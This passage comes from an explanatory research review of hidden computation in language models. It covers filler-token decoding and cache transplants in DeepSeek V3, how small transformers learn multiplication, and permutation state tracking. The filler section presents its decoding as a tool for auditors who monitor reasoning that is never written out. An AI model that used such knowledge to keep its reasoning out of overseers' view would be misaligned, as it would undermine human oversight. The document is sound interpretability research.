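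For the equations, the researchers pooled the readings from all filler positions and checked whether each value was among the five highest-scoring numbers. They found the value corresponding to 81 in the example on 95% of the problems that DeepSeek V3 solved, the one corresponding to 243 on 86%, and the final answer on 65%. They found the product before the subtraction (102 in the example) on 42%, and the number given in the prompt (51) on only 22%. When they scored each problem against the readings from a different problem, every rate fell below 2%.

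The lens rarely finds the given number here, so most of the values it decodes are results rather than copies of the input. The model may not have computed all of these results at the dots, however. It could have computed 81 while processing the definition of da and then copied it to the filler. The value 243 is better evidence of computation at the dots, since nothing in the prompt requires tripling da until the last few tokens of the question.

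The layout also fits the limits on serial depth. Across 500 problems per condition, the values emerged through the layers in the same order at the filler positions as they do at the answer position without filler. With written reasoning, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that computation with filler is more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation. They base this on a visual comparison for one task, but it is what one would expect from the architecture.

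*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) had already decoded filler positions in this way. It applied the logit lens to a transformer trained on 3SUM with filler and recovered the hidden characters from the ranking of possible tokens. But small models had learned that task only when their training also included the written sums, so it was natural for such a model to represent them. DeepSeek V3 is not known to have had comparable training.

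### Decoding without knowing the problem

An auditor monitoring hidden reasoning wouldn't know which values to look for, so Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that uses only the model's internal activity. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers, subtracts each token's average score across all problems, adds up what remains, and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A separate language model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, then guesses what the first model was working on.

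In one sample list, the Chinese word for boron came first, and the rest of the top eight included "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ". The question was evidently about boron (element 5) and neptunium (element 93), whose atomic numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium.

With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the procedure recovered the hidden values in 82–94% of correctly answered problems, depending on the task and model. When the researchers gave the judge the list from another problem, it succeeded only around 1% of the time. But the judge contributes a good deal on some tasks. For pairs of elements in DeepSeek V3, the two atomic numbers were the top two numbers in the list only 35% of the time, while Sonnet named both in 82% of cases. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the lists, Sonnet dropped to 36%. When they kept the words but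 replaced the two atomic numbers with random ones, it still got 39%, presumably by using its knowledge of the periodic table. So the 82% for element pairs measures what an informed reader can infer from the activity. The equations have made-up variable names, which offer no such clues. There, the values could be read directly from the list 82% of the time, and the judge added almost nothing.

The readings also help locate errors. When DeepSeek V3 added the atomic numbers of two elements incorrectly, both atomic numbers were among the top two numbers in 55% of cases, compared with 34% when it answered correctly. The correct sum was among the top five in only 7% of the wrong cases, compared with 44% of the right ones. The sum's absence is expected when the model is about to output a wrong number, but the presence of both atomic numbers means that it had usually retrieved the facts and failed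 to add them. On questions about capital cities, the city's name was harder to find in the wrong cases, so the model sometimes failed to recall it.

### Transplanting the cache

A value can be present at the filler positions without affecting the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested for an effect by moving the contents of these positions from one problem to another.

The answer to the Mozart question is 35 + 93 = 128. A second question asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 14 + 93 = 107. The experimenters run the model on both questions and keep the two key-value caches. In the Mozart cache, they overwrite the keys and values at the filler positions, in every layer, with those from the silicon question, and leave the entries for the text about Mozart unchanged. The model then predicts the answer from the edited cache. If it relies on what is stored at the filler positions,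 107 should become more likely.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3. The donor is the problem that supplies the filler contents, and a rank of 1 would mean that the donor's answer was the model's top choice.

| Task | Pairs | Dots | Rank of donor's answer before → after | Model gives donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 500 | 100 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| System of equations | 409 | 100 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
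| Two elements, first one differs | 405 | 50 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
| Two elements, second one differs | 436 | 50 | 90 → about 32 | 2.8% |

The transplant rarely makes the model give the donor's answer. On the equations, it changed the answer in 35% of pairs, usually to a wrong answer other than the donor's. The donor's answer may be rare because the original question is still in the model's input. For single facts, the model gave the donor's answer more often, in 22% of pairs, when it had solved the donor problem but failed the receiving one. Even so, damage alone wouldn't move the donor's answer up dozens or hundreds of places in the model's ranking, so the filler positions must carry information specific to the problem.

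The tests with two elements included a stricter control. The 50 dots and the label made up 53 filler positions. The logit lens had found the first atomic number at 12 of them in more than 15% of cases. Transplanting only those 12 moved the donor's answer by 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole region. Transplanting the other 41 moved it by 12 places and never produced a swap. For the second atomic number, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect. The positions where the lens detected the numbers were therefore the ones that mattered most to the answer, so its readings are unlikely to be an artefact.

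This is causal evidence that the answer depends on what the model stored at the filler positions, whose text is the same for every problem, and it is much stronger evidence than a gain in accuracy. It is less clear what the transplants moved. The silicon and Mozart questions both add 93, so the model should output 107 if it takes the 14 from the dots and adds 93 itself, but 107 is also the donor's finished answer. A transplant between questions with different addends would distinguish these explanations. If the Mozart question added 40 instead, a model that took only the fact from the dots should answer 54 rather than 107. The published pairs always share the rest of the arithmetic, so they can't settle this. The test on selected positions makes it less likely that the finished answer explains everything, since the first atomic number appears mostly in the early filler and the sum near the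 end.

### How far the finding extends

The order in which the two atomic numbers appear is fairly stable. Brauer and colleagues found the same order in both models, with dots and with counting, and with 10 dots as well as 50. The exact positions are less stable. Most of the analyses used compressed versions of the models, and when the team repeated one analysis on DeepSeek V3 at its original precision, the best position for the second atomic number moved four positions later. Each number is also spread over several positions. Every prompt within a task had the same layout and the same five solved examples, so the examples may have produced this arrangement, and another prompt might produce a different one.

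The experimenters usually supplied the filler, whereas a model that fully improvised a memory would also make the space for it. Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 that was trained to reason in writing, comes a little closer. Asked to write the filler itself before solving equations, it followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts. On those, accuracy was 29% without filler, 39% with 25 dots and 46% with counting to 25. Only 1% of the attempts contained written reasoning, so reasoning in the text can't explain much of the gain. However, the model was following an instruction and five examples, and did not come up with the technique on its own.

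It is uncertain whether other models store values this way. Baherwani and colleagues examined Qwen3-235B's internal activity while it counted the variables in short pieces of code. The model does better on this task when the filler is animal names than when it is Fibonacci numbers. From layer 15 on, a probe could also predict the correct answer from the filler activity better with animal names. Copying activity in the first 30 or so layers from a run with animal names into one with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, though copying a single position was not enough. The experiment swapped activity between kinds of filler rather than between problems, so it doesn't identify any stored value. They note that the early activity may steer later computation without containing a result.

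All the decoded values are numbers or names that a token can express. The logit lens would miss a value that the network stores in directions unrelated to its vocabulary, and it is unclear how to look for something like a plan.

### Tests in which DeepSeek V3 did not benefit

Some reports appear to contradict these results. For example, a reader commented on Greenblatt's post on the Redwood Research blog that DeepSeek V3 had shown no statistically significant gain from filler. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the reader didn't give the task, prompt or number of problems, and added that the testers had not considered contamination. If the model had memorised many of the answers, filler could have done little to improve its accuracy.

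Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* provides more useful data. It also reports no significant gain for DeepSeek V3, on freshly generated sums. The table compares this result with the others for the DeepSeek V3 family.

| Source | Model | Task | Solved examples | Problems | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* | V3 | Nested sums | 10 | Probably 600 | 16.7% | 18.0% |
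| Baherwani and colleagues | V3.2 | Nested sums | 10 | 1,000 | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | V3.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 10 | 1,000 | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Brauer and colleagues | V3 | Two elements | 5 | 1,500 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Brauer and colleagues | V3 | One fact plus a number | 5 | 800 | 54% | 72% |
| Brauer and colleagues | V3 | System of equations | 5 | 800 | 31.1% | 61.0% |

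Sample size explains only a little of the discrepancy. Greenblatt's result (p = 0.34) is compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about four. That range includes an effect as small as the one for two elements, but not a gain of 18 or 30 points. The prompts are also similar. Both ask for an immediate answer, announce the filler, and end with "Answer:".

That leaves the task as the most likely reason. The results for V3.2 support this, since the same prompt and filler helped it with multiplication but not with nested sums. Gemini 3 Pro's results also varied by task. In Greenblatt's data, counting to 100 cut its accuracy on nested sums from 53% to 32%, while counting to 300 nearly doubled its accuracy on chains of three facts. The reports on DeepSeek V3 are therefore compatible, but filler probably does fail to help it on nested sums. Those sums often need longer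 chains than the equations do, and their intermediate values can run into the thousands. The model may run out of layers, or it may be unable to hold such large numbers reliably. Decoding the filler positions during nested sums could help distinguish these explanations by showing which intermediate values the model reaches before it goes wrong.

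## Multiplication, and training that makes a model keep partial results

Researchers don't know everything in DeepSeek V3's training data, so they can't tell how the model came to store values at filler positions. This is easier to work out for small models trained from scratch on a single task. Multiplying two four-digit numbers is a popular choice because it requires many intermediate results and transformers often fail to learn it.

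### What each digit of the answer requires

To multiply 4,738 by 2,956, one can work from right to left. For each place, one adds up the products of all digit pairs that belong to it, then adds the carry from the previous place. The last digit of this running sum goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry.

| Place | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
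| Units | 8×6 = 48 | 0 | 48 | 8 |
| Tens | 3×6 + 8×5 = 58 | 4 | 62 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 7×6 + 3×5 + 8×9 = 129 | 6 | 135 | 5 |
| Thousands | 4×6 + 7×5 + 3×9 + 8×2 = 102 | 13 | 115 | 5 |
| Ten thousands | 4×5 + 7×9 + 3×2 = 89 | 11 | 100 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | 4×9 + 7×2 = 50 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Millions | 4×2 = 8 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Ten millions | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer is 14,005,528. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, then the running sum ĉ, the answer digit c and the carry r at place k are

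ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

The ten-thousands digit depends on 13 of the 16 products: three in its own column and ten in the columns to the right. If the carry into that column had been 10 instead of 11, the sum there would have been 99 and the answer 13,995,528, with three wrong digits. Someone working on paper can forget the earlier products once they have the carry. A model that writes its answer from right to left can reread the digits it has written, but the thousands column sums to 115 and the model writes only the 5 of that sum, so it has to keep the 11 inside the network or work it out again.

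### Training on answers alone

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared a small transformer that fails at this task with one of the same design that succeeds. Both have two layers, each with four attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side. Both read and write numbers with their digits in reverse, so the example becomes 8374 * 6592 and the answer 82550041.

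With standard training, in which the model sees only questions and answers, it got about 1% of the products completely right, although about 81% of the digits were correct. Extending training from 13 to 60 passes through the data did not help. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better, at 1% of products and 80% of digits. The small model quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, then the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. The leading digit is easier to learn than the number of digit products contributing to it suggests, because the first digits of the two factors largely determine it.

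Large models can still multiply, as the filler experiments showed. The small models are useful because researchers can change one part of the training and see whether the result changes.

### Written steps that gradually disappear

The successful model had learned by implicit chain of thought, a method that Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, developed in its current form. The model first learns to write out its working, and training then removes the working a little at a time. For 12 × 34, the full working is 48 + 360, which in reversed digits is 84 + 063, and the answer is 804. Once the model can write all of this, training drops the first 8, so that the model has to continue from the question directly with 4 + 063. Then it drops the 4, the plus sign and so on, until the model has to write 804 immediately. With x for the question, y for the answer and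 z₁ … zₘ for the tokens of the working, the model minimises

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x)

where s, the number of removed tokens, rises from zero to m.

The procedure is delicate because each removal changes what the model has to predict, which makes the error jump. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data, cleared the optimiser's running statistics after each removal, and in about 2% of cases removed extra tokens early to make the change to the next stage smaller. When they left out either the clearing or the early removals on seven-digit numbers, accuracy dropped to zero at some point and didn't recover. Removing 16 tokens per pass also failed. Even with the full method, one run on nine-digit numbers succeeded and another that differed only in its random seed failed.

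When the training works, the gains are large. The table shows the share of correct products for GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Working written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Working gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an earlier version of the idea, training an additional network to predict the hidden states of a model that writes out its steps. With GPT-2 Small, this method multiplied four-digit numbers with 97% accuracy but five-digit numbers with only 10%.

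The written working for a nine-digit multiplication has 246 tokens, far more than the model has layers. This is compatible with the limits on serial depth because the digit products don't depend on each other, so the model can compute them in parallel at different positions. The model did much worse when Deng and colleagues removed the working from the end instead of the beginning. They suspect this is because the model can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question, whereas the last steps depend on the others and have to fit into the few positions just before the answer. On 11-digit numbers, the model still needed some of the written working.

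### What the successful model stores

Bai and colleagues used this method to train their two-layer model from scratch, and the model solved all 1,000 test problems. They then looked for the products and running sums inside it.

In the first layer, each attention head at a given position attends to two digits, one from each number. For the hundreds digit of the example, the model needs 7×6, 3×5 and 8×9, plus whatever carries over from 3×6, 8×5 and 8×6. At the position where the model reads the 6 of 2,956, first-layer heads fetch the 7 and the 6. At the position of the 9, one head fetches the 3 and the 5, and another fetches the 8 and the 9. First-layer heads fetch the remaining pairs, 3 and 6 and 8 and 5, at the position of the first answer digit. Just before the model writes the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to these positions and retrieve what the first layer stored there. Only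 8×6 has no clear place in this pattern, and it affects the hundreds digit least.

Bai and colleagues describe this as caching partial products and retrieving them later. The positions are mostly digits of the question and the answer, and nobody marked them for storing products. But the attention pattern alone shows only that the two digits of each pair meet at one position. A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of a vector for each, which identifies the pair but is not yet their product.

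The probe for the running sum gives some evidence that the model also multiplies the digit pairs it brings together. The researchers trained one weight vector per answer digit to predict the running sum, ĉₖ, from the second layer, between its attention and feed-forward stages. The probe's error was much lower for the successful model than for the failed one. The probe can only compute a weighted sum, so it can't multiply two digits itself, and attention mostly adds up the values it retrieves. If the running sum is readable right after the second layer's attention stage, the first layer has probably already multiplied the pairs at the positions where it brought them together.

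The model computes products at earlier positions and uses them at later ones, as working memory requires. The running sum, however, appears only in the last layer, where later positions can't access it. For the next digit, the model apparently collects the products again and builds a new sum, instead of passing on a carry as a person would.

The digits themselves have a wave-like code. Ten numbers, one for each digit n from 0 to 9, can describe how a part of the network responds to the digits. Bai and colleagues found that six functions reproduce these lists well:

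1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ

The typical fit explains 84% of the variation for the input vectors and 99% for the final layer. Six functions fitted to ten random values would explain about 56% on average. When the final layer's digit representations are plotted in three dimensions, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another parallel to it. The standard model shows no such pattern. This representation suits the last step of each column because adding 10 to n turns the angle 2πn/10 through a full circle, so 135 and 5 have the same angle. The pattern shows how the model represents digits, but not that it holds them for later use.

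The researchers also changed single digits of the question and measured the effect on the scores for each answer digit. In the successful model, the digits influenced the parts of the answer that they should, while in the failed model the early digits had too little influence on the middle of the answer. This intervention on the input confirms that the successful model uses the right digits. A direct test of the memory would replace the stored product 42 with 36 and check whether the hundreds digit changes from 5 to 9. Without that test, the evidence is a detailed and plausible mechanism, a decodable running sum and perfect accuracy.

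### A training signal for the running sum

If the standard model fails because it never learns to form running sums, training it to form them should fix the problem. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and added its squared error in predicting the running sum ĉₖ to the usual training objective. The same two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. It learned the outer digits first, as before, and then worked inward to the digits the standard model had failed to learn.

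The added signal specified which value the model should compute, but not where to store the products. The model still developed similar attention patterns, which bring pairs of digits together at earlier positions. It also developed a new head that attends at once to all the digits relevant to an answer digit.

Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit multiplication, and the failure comes from training. Bai and colleagues conclude that standard training gets stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights improves the model although much better weights exist. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* instead attributes the failure partly to the lack of "an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information". Bai and colleagues' results contradict this, because the failed and successful models had the same architecture.

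It would also be too strong to conclude that training on answers alone can't find the solution. GPT-2 Small got 29% of four-digit products right with such training, on 808,000 examples, ten times as many as Bai and colleagues report using. Deng and colleagues also cite a model with two billion parameters, MathGLM, that reached 95% without written steps. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, obtained 99.9% on five-digit numbers with a small transformer and no written steps. They made three changes:

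| Changes to the training | Correct products |
|---|---|
| None (one layer) | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers and more easy examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

In the easy examples, the second factor had at most one nonzero digit, so the model could practise single rows of the multiplication before it had to add several. The training didn't label any intermediate values. The methods a model can learn through "ordinary training" therefore depend heavily on the choice of examples and the order of the digits.

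### An empty space for the carry

An even simpler change is to put a space between the digits. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit multiplications, with only the answers given. The model got 1% of the products right without spaces, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with them. They ran the version without spaces only once, but the gap is very large.

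Without spaces, the vector at one answer digit has to represent that digit and predict the next, whereas a space gives the model a vector it can use entirely for the digit that follows. Satariyan and colleagues think this probably explains the improvement, but they haven't ruled out other explanations, such as the extra positions for computation or easier column alignment.

Their models write the leading digit first, so the lower digits are not yet in the text when the model needs their carries. The researchers found that the internal states at the space before each digit form a ring, where position corresponds to the carry into that column, from 0 to 30. In the last layer this order disappears, and the states group by the digit the model is about to write.

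They then tested whether the model uses this state. Suppose the digit products in the thousands column add up to 102 in two problems, but the carry into that column is 10 in the first and 5 in the second. The correct thousands digits are then 2 and 7. The researchers replaced the vector at the space before the thousands digit in the first problem with the vector from the second. If the vector contains the carry and later layers use it, the model should now write 7. It did so in 46%, 67% and 84% of cases when they replaced the vector after the third, fourth and fifth layers, respectively. Replacing the vector at any other position had almost no effect. With other pairs of carries, the thousands digit shifted by the predicted amount in 95–100% of cases.

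This is the most direct evidence in the multiplication studies that a model holds an intermediate result and uses it. But the pairs share the same column sum, so the vector might contain the running sum (107 in the second problem) instead of the carry alone. Either value would be an intermediate result, so the doubt is only about which one the model holds. The transplants between DeepSeek V3's filler positions left a similar ambiguity.

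In the ten-thousands column, by contrast, replacing the vector at the column's own space had no effect through the fourth layer. The carry mattered first at the space before the next higher digit, which depends on the same carry, and then at the column's own space. The model apparently works out the carry at one position and passes it to another. Most of the remaining errors were off by one, as one would expect if the model sometimes holds a slightly wrong carry.

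These models learned to keep a carry from the task and the format alone, without being told to or trained on carries. It is doubtful, however, that large language models multiply in the same way. Satariyan and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and others, who found that pretrained models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb for particular ranges of numbers and have no dedicated mechanism for carries.

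*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that the need to connect distant digits comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer, rather than from multiplication itself. Wei places the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and repeatedly applies one rule that uses only neighbouring cells. Products move diagonally to the column where they are added, and carries move one cell at a time. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and then made no errors in tests with numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

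The demonstration supports the view that format matters, but the task still requires memory. The grid supplies every partial product at the start and has a cell for each running sum. The network can take as many steps as it needs, and Wei trained it on the correct result of each step. A transformer that answers directly has to work out the partial products and running sums in its own vectors, within a fixed number of layers.

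### Storage that researchers supply

In the multiplication studies, researchers influenced what a model computes, but training determined where the results are stored. Other studies deliberately add storage. Their success shows that a model can learn to use storage it is given, but provides little evidence about whether models create their own when none is provided.

In *Reasoning in Memory*, a method that Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, introduced in May, the store is a row of "memory blocks" after the question. Each block consists of an opening marker, two blank tokens and a closing marker. The blocks are the same for every question, like filler, and the model processes them all in one forward pass. Training has two stages:

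- In the first stage, a problem with T written steps gets T blocks. After each block, the model has to predict the next written step, and after the last one the answer. It can attend to the question and the blocks so far, but not to any other written step.
- In the second stage, every problem gets eight blocks, and the model has to predict the final answer after each. The written steps are gone, and later blocks count for more.

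Aichberger and Hochreiter trained three models on about 386,000 school word problems and tested them on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems. They compared the method with answering directly, writing out the steps, and Coconut, an older technique that feeds the model's internal vectors back in as input. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Direct answer | Coconut | Memory blocks | Written steps |
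|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 31.1% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 36.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

The blocks add almost no delay. The 1-billion-parameter model starts its answer after 16 milliseconds, compared with 420 when it writes out its steps. On GSM-Hard, a harder set, the scores with memory blocks were only 7.8%, 10.5% and 12.0%, though still higher than those for direct answers and Coconut. The advantage over Coconut is also less certain than it appears in the table, because another group had reported 50.6% for Coconut on the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.1% for memory blocks when the best version was selected in a comparable way.

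The evidence that the blocks work as a memory is weaker than the evidence that the training helps. Aichberger and Hochreiter show that the vectors at the blocks come to differ between questions and between blocks, and that a probe can use them to predict whether the answer will be right. Neither result shows that the blocks hold intermediate values, and Aichberger and Hochreiter didn't swap block contents between questions to see whether the answers would change to match. In the first stage, the model can attend to the question when it predicts a step, so it could work out some steps without using the earlier blocks.

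After the second stage, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed near 43% across a wide range of block counts and block sizes. Aichberger and Hochreiter count this as robustness, but it also suggests that additional blocks contribute little. If each block held one step of a chain, removing several should lower accuracy. Training with the second stage alone did clearly worse, so the written steps in the first stage account for much of the benefit. As with filler, the blocks can't increase the number of dependent steps the model can perform in one pass, which may be why written steps still work better.

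Dimitris Papailiopoulos leaves even less for the model to learn. In *Weight-Space Micromachines* (2026), a November post on his own blog, he describes "implants", small modules that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote as network weights and attached to small open models. The original model's weights stay frozen, and each module stays inactive until needed. One is a calculator that raises accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. Others write an intermediate result directly into the model's internal states. Another is a small memory that lets the model retry a problem and vote on its attempts within a single call.

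Papailiopoulos reports that the modules raised the base version of Qwen3-0.6B from 41% to 55% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 13% to 35% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. When he also trained the model by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers), it reached 80% on GSM8K with the modules and 68% without them. These are his own figures, and they measure the modules together, so they don't show how much the memory for retries contributes. The agent also chose what to build by reading the model's mistakes and kept a module if scores went up, so the modules may be fitted to these particular tests.

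There is little doubt about where such a module stores a result or what the result means, because the agent wrote the mechanism. Researchers can't be as sure of this in the multiplication models, but those models are better evidence about improvisation, because their storage arose during training and researchers had to discover it afterward.

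## How models keep track of a changing situation

In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups, swaps the cups and asks where the ball is. A player who misses one swap can't recover, because each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous ones. Researchers call this kind of task state tracking. People also track state when they follow a chess game or the variables in a program. The obvious method is to keep the current arrangement in mind and update it after every change.

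A transformer using this method in a single pass would need roughly one layer per swap, so one with 80 layers would lose track after about 80 swaps. Whether a transformer can do better depends on the number of objects.

### Why five objects are harder than three

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a shortcut for tracking a series of rearrangements of three objects. If the objects are the corners of a triangle, every rearrangement is a rotation, a flip or a combination of the two. A rotation followed by a flip has the same effect as the flip followed by the opposite rotation. One can therefore move all the flips to the front of the series, reversing each rotation that a flip passes. The result then depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even and on what the rotations add up to. Both are counts, which a fixed number of layers can compute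 in parallel for a series of any length.

Rearrangements of four objects also break down into counts, in more stages, but rearrangements of five do not. Barrington showed in 1986 that any problem in the class NC¹ can be rewritten as tracking rearrangements (permutations) of five objects. Fixed-depth transformers can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, so if one could track five objects through any number of rearrangements, the two classes would be equal. The limit on tracking five objects therefore depends on the unproved assumption that the classes differ. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) derives the same conditional limit for common state-space models, a newer alternative to transformers. Traditional recurrent networks, which update one internal state at every step, can track five objects easily.

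The limit applies only to series of unlimited length. A model can combine the changes in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) uses this idea to prove that, for some choice of weights, a transformer with d layers can follow a series of up to

2^((d − 9)/4)

changes. For 80 layers, that is about 220,000.

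### Two procedures that trained models learn

Li and colleagues trained language models on series of permutations to find out which method transformers learn in practice. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small open model already trained on general text. Others used GPT-2 and larger Pythia models, with and without such pretraining. They generated a million series of 100 permutations for three objects and another million for five, and set aside a tenth of them for analysis. At every position in a series, the model had to output the arrangement reached so far.

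If a model updated the arrangement one change at a time, it would have the correct arrangement for one more position in the series after each layer, whereas if it combined neighbouring changes, the number of correct positions would double with each layer. The researchers trained linear probes to read the arrangement from the model's internal activity. The share of positions where the probes succeeded rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if the model combines neighbouring changes.

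They also ran the model on one of two series that differed only in the first permutation, and replaced its activity over a stretch of positions at the start with activity from the other series. In early layers, replacing a short stretch was enough to change the model's answer to the one for the other series. In deeper layers, the stretch had to be exponentially longer, because the information about the first permutation had moved to later positions.

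Li and colleagues found two procedures that fit these patterns. Suppose cups A to E stand in places 1 to 5, and someone swaps the cups in eight pairs of places, in this order: 1 and 2; 2 and 3; 4 and 5; 1 and 4; 3 and 5; 2 and 3; 1 and 5; 2 and 5. The associative procedure works out the joint effect of consecutive swaps before working out which arrangement they apply to. The table shows each joint effect as the order it would produce from ABCDE.

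| Round | Joint effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: BCADE; swaps 3–4: EBCAD; swaps 5–6: AEBDC; swaps 7–8: EACDB |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: ECABD; swaps 5–8: CABDE |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: AECBD |

Here CABDE means that the third cup moves to the first place, the first cup to the second, and the second cup to the third. Applying this to ECABD gives AECBD, the same order as making the swaps one at a time. Eight swaps take three rounds, and the 100 changes in the experiment take seven.

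The parity-associative procedure first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Eight is even, which leaves 60 of the 120 possible arrangements. These include AECBD but not EACBD, which is one swap away. The model then combines neighbouring changes in a tree, as before, to find the right arrangement among the 60. The permutations in the experiment could move several objects at once, but each is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps. The model therefore only has to count the odd ones, which attention can do in the early layers. In the models that used this procedure, Li and colleagues found attention heads that focused on the odd permutations. They found none in the associative models.

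Both kinds of model work almost perfectly up to a certain length, usually close to the length they were trained on, and then fail abruptly. The associative models generally stay accurate for longer. The parity-associative models still get the parity right beyond the point where they get the arrangement wrong. In one experiment, the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer series. After training on 25 changes, the associative models could also handle 50, but the parity-associative ones could not.

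Which procedure a model learns depends partly on chance. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and changing only the order of the training examples could change which one a model learned. Pythia models mostly learned the associative procedure if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative procedure if they had not. Size had little effect. Training a model to predict parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative procedure.

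Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, examined what information a model retains after it loses track of the exact arrangement. They trained much smaller transformers from scratch, also on series of 100 changes. With five objects, the models got the parity right 79% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the run. When the parity was right, the arrangement was right only about 1.65% of the time, close to the one in 60 expected from guessing among the arrangements with that parity. In 28 runs on seven related tasks, shuffling the earlier changes had little effect on the predictions at this length, so the models were evidently counting changes without regard to their order.

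### Memory for changes instead of situations

The associative procedure meets the functional definition of working memory, though in an unusual way. The model works out the joint effect of swaps 5–8, holds it until the next round, and combines it with the effect of swaps 1–4, which it fetches from an earlier position. The effect of swaps 5–8 is a rule for rearranging any five objects and doesn't specify where the cups are at that point, which is what a person following the game would remember.

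These models also compute the arrangement after every swap, because the training required an answer at each position. But they don't use the arrangement after swap 7 to work out the one after swap 8. In the idealised procedure, the eighth position uses the result for the first four swaps. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) quotes Belinda Li: "Instead of following state changes step-by-step, the models organize them into hierarchies."

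The evidence for this memory is causal but coarse. The main interventions replaced whole stretches of activity, and the probes tested for arrangements and their parity, not for the combined effect of a run of swaps in the middle, such as swaps 5–8. Li and colleagues regard the patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for the two procedures.

Zhang and Li ran a more specific test on recurrent networks trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects. They found a few directions in the internal state that narrowed the arrangement down to a small group of possibilities. They swapped this part of the state between two series of changes, then gave the network the same further changes. Its later predictions followed the group from the other series. This is good evidence that these networks carry a record of the situation forward and update it, which transformers seem not to do.

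All of this is within what the transformers' architecture allows, since seven rounds fit easily into the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. Theorists had used the associative procedure in proofs before anyone found it in a trained model. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative procedure, so training produced a method that researchers apparently hadn't thought of.

Ordinary training on text probably doesn't produce either procedure. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B two permutations of five objects and asked for the combined result without visible reasoning. It was right in 3 of 100 cases and usually repeated the second permutation. When it could reason in writing, it got 96 right, so it had understood the task. Two permutations are far too few for the depth limit to matter,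 which suggests that the model had never learned to combine permutations internally.

The form of training probably matters a great deal. Li and colleagues gave their models the correct arrangement after every change. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the same kind of problem into program traces, in which print statements occasionally show the values of variables. Transformers failed to learn the task from these traces, but suitable recurrent networks succeeded.

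### Which box is the apple in?

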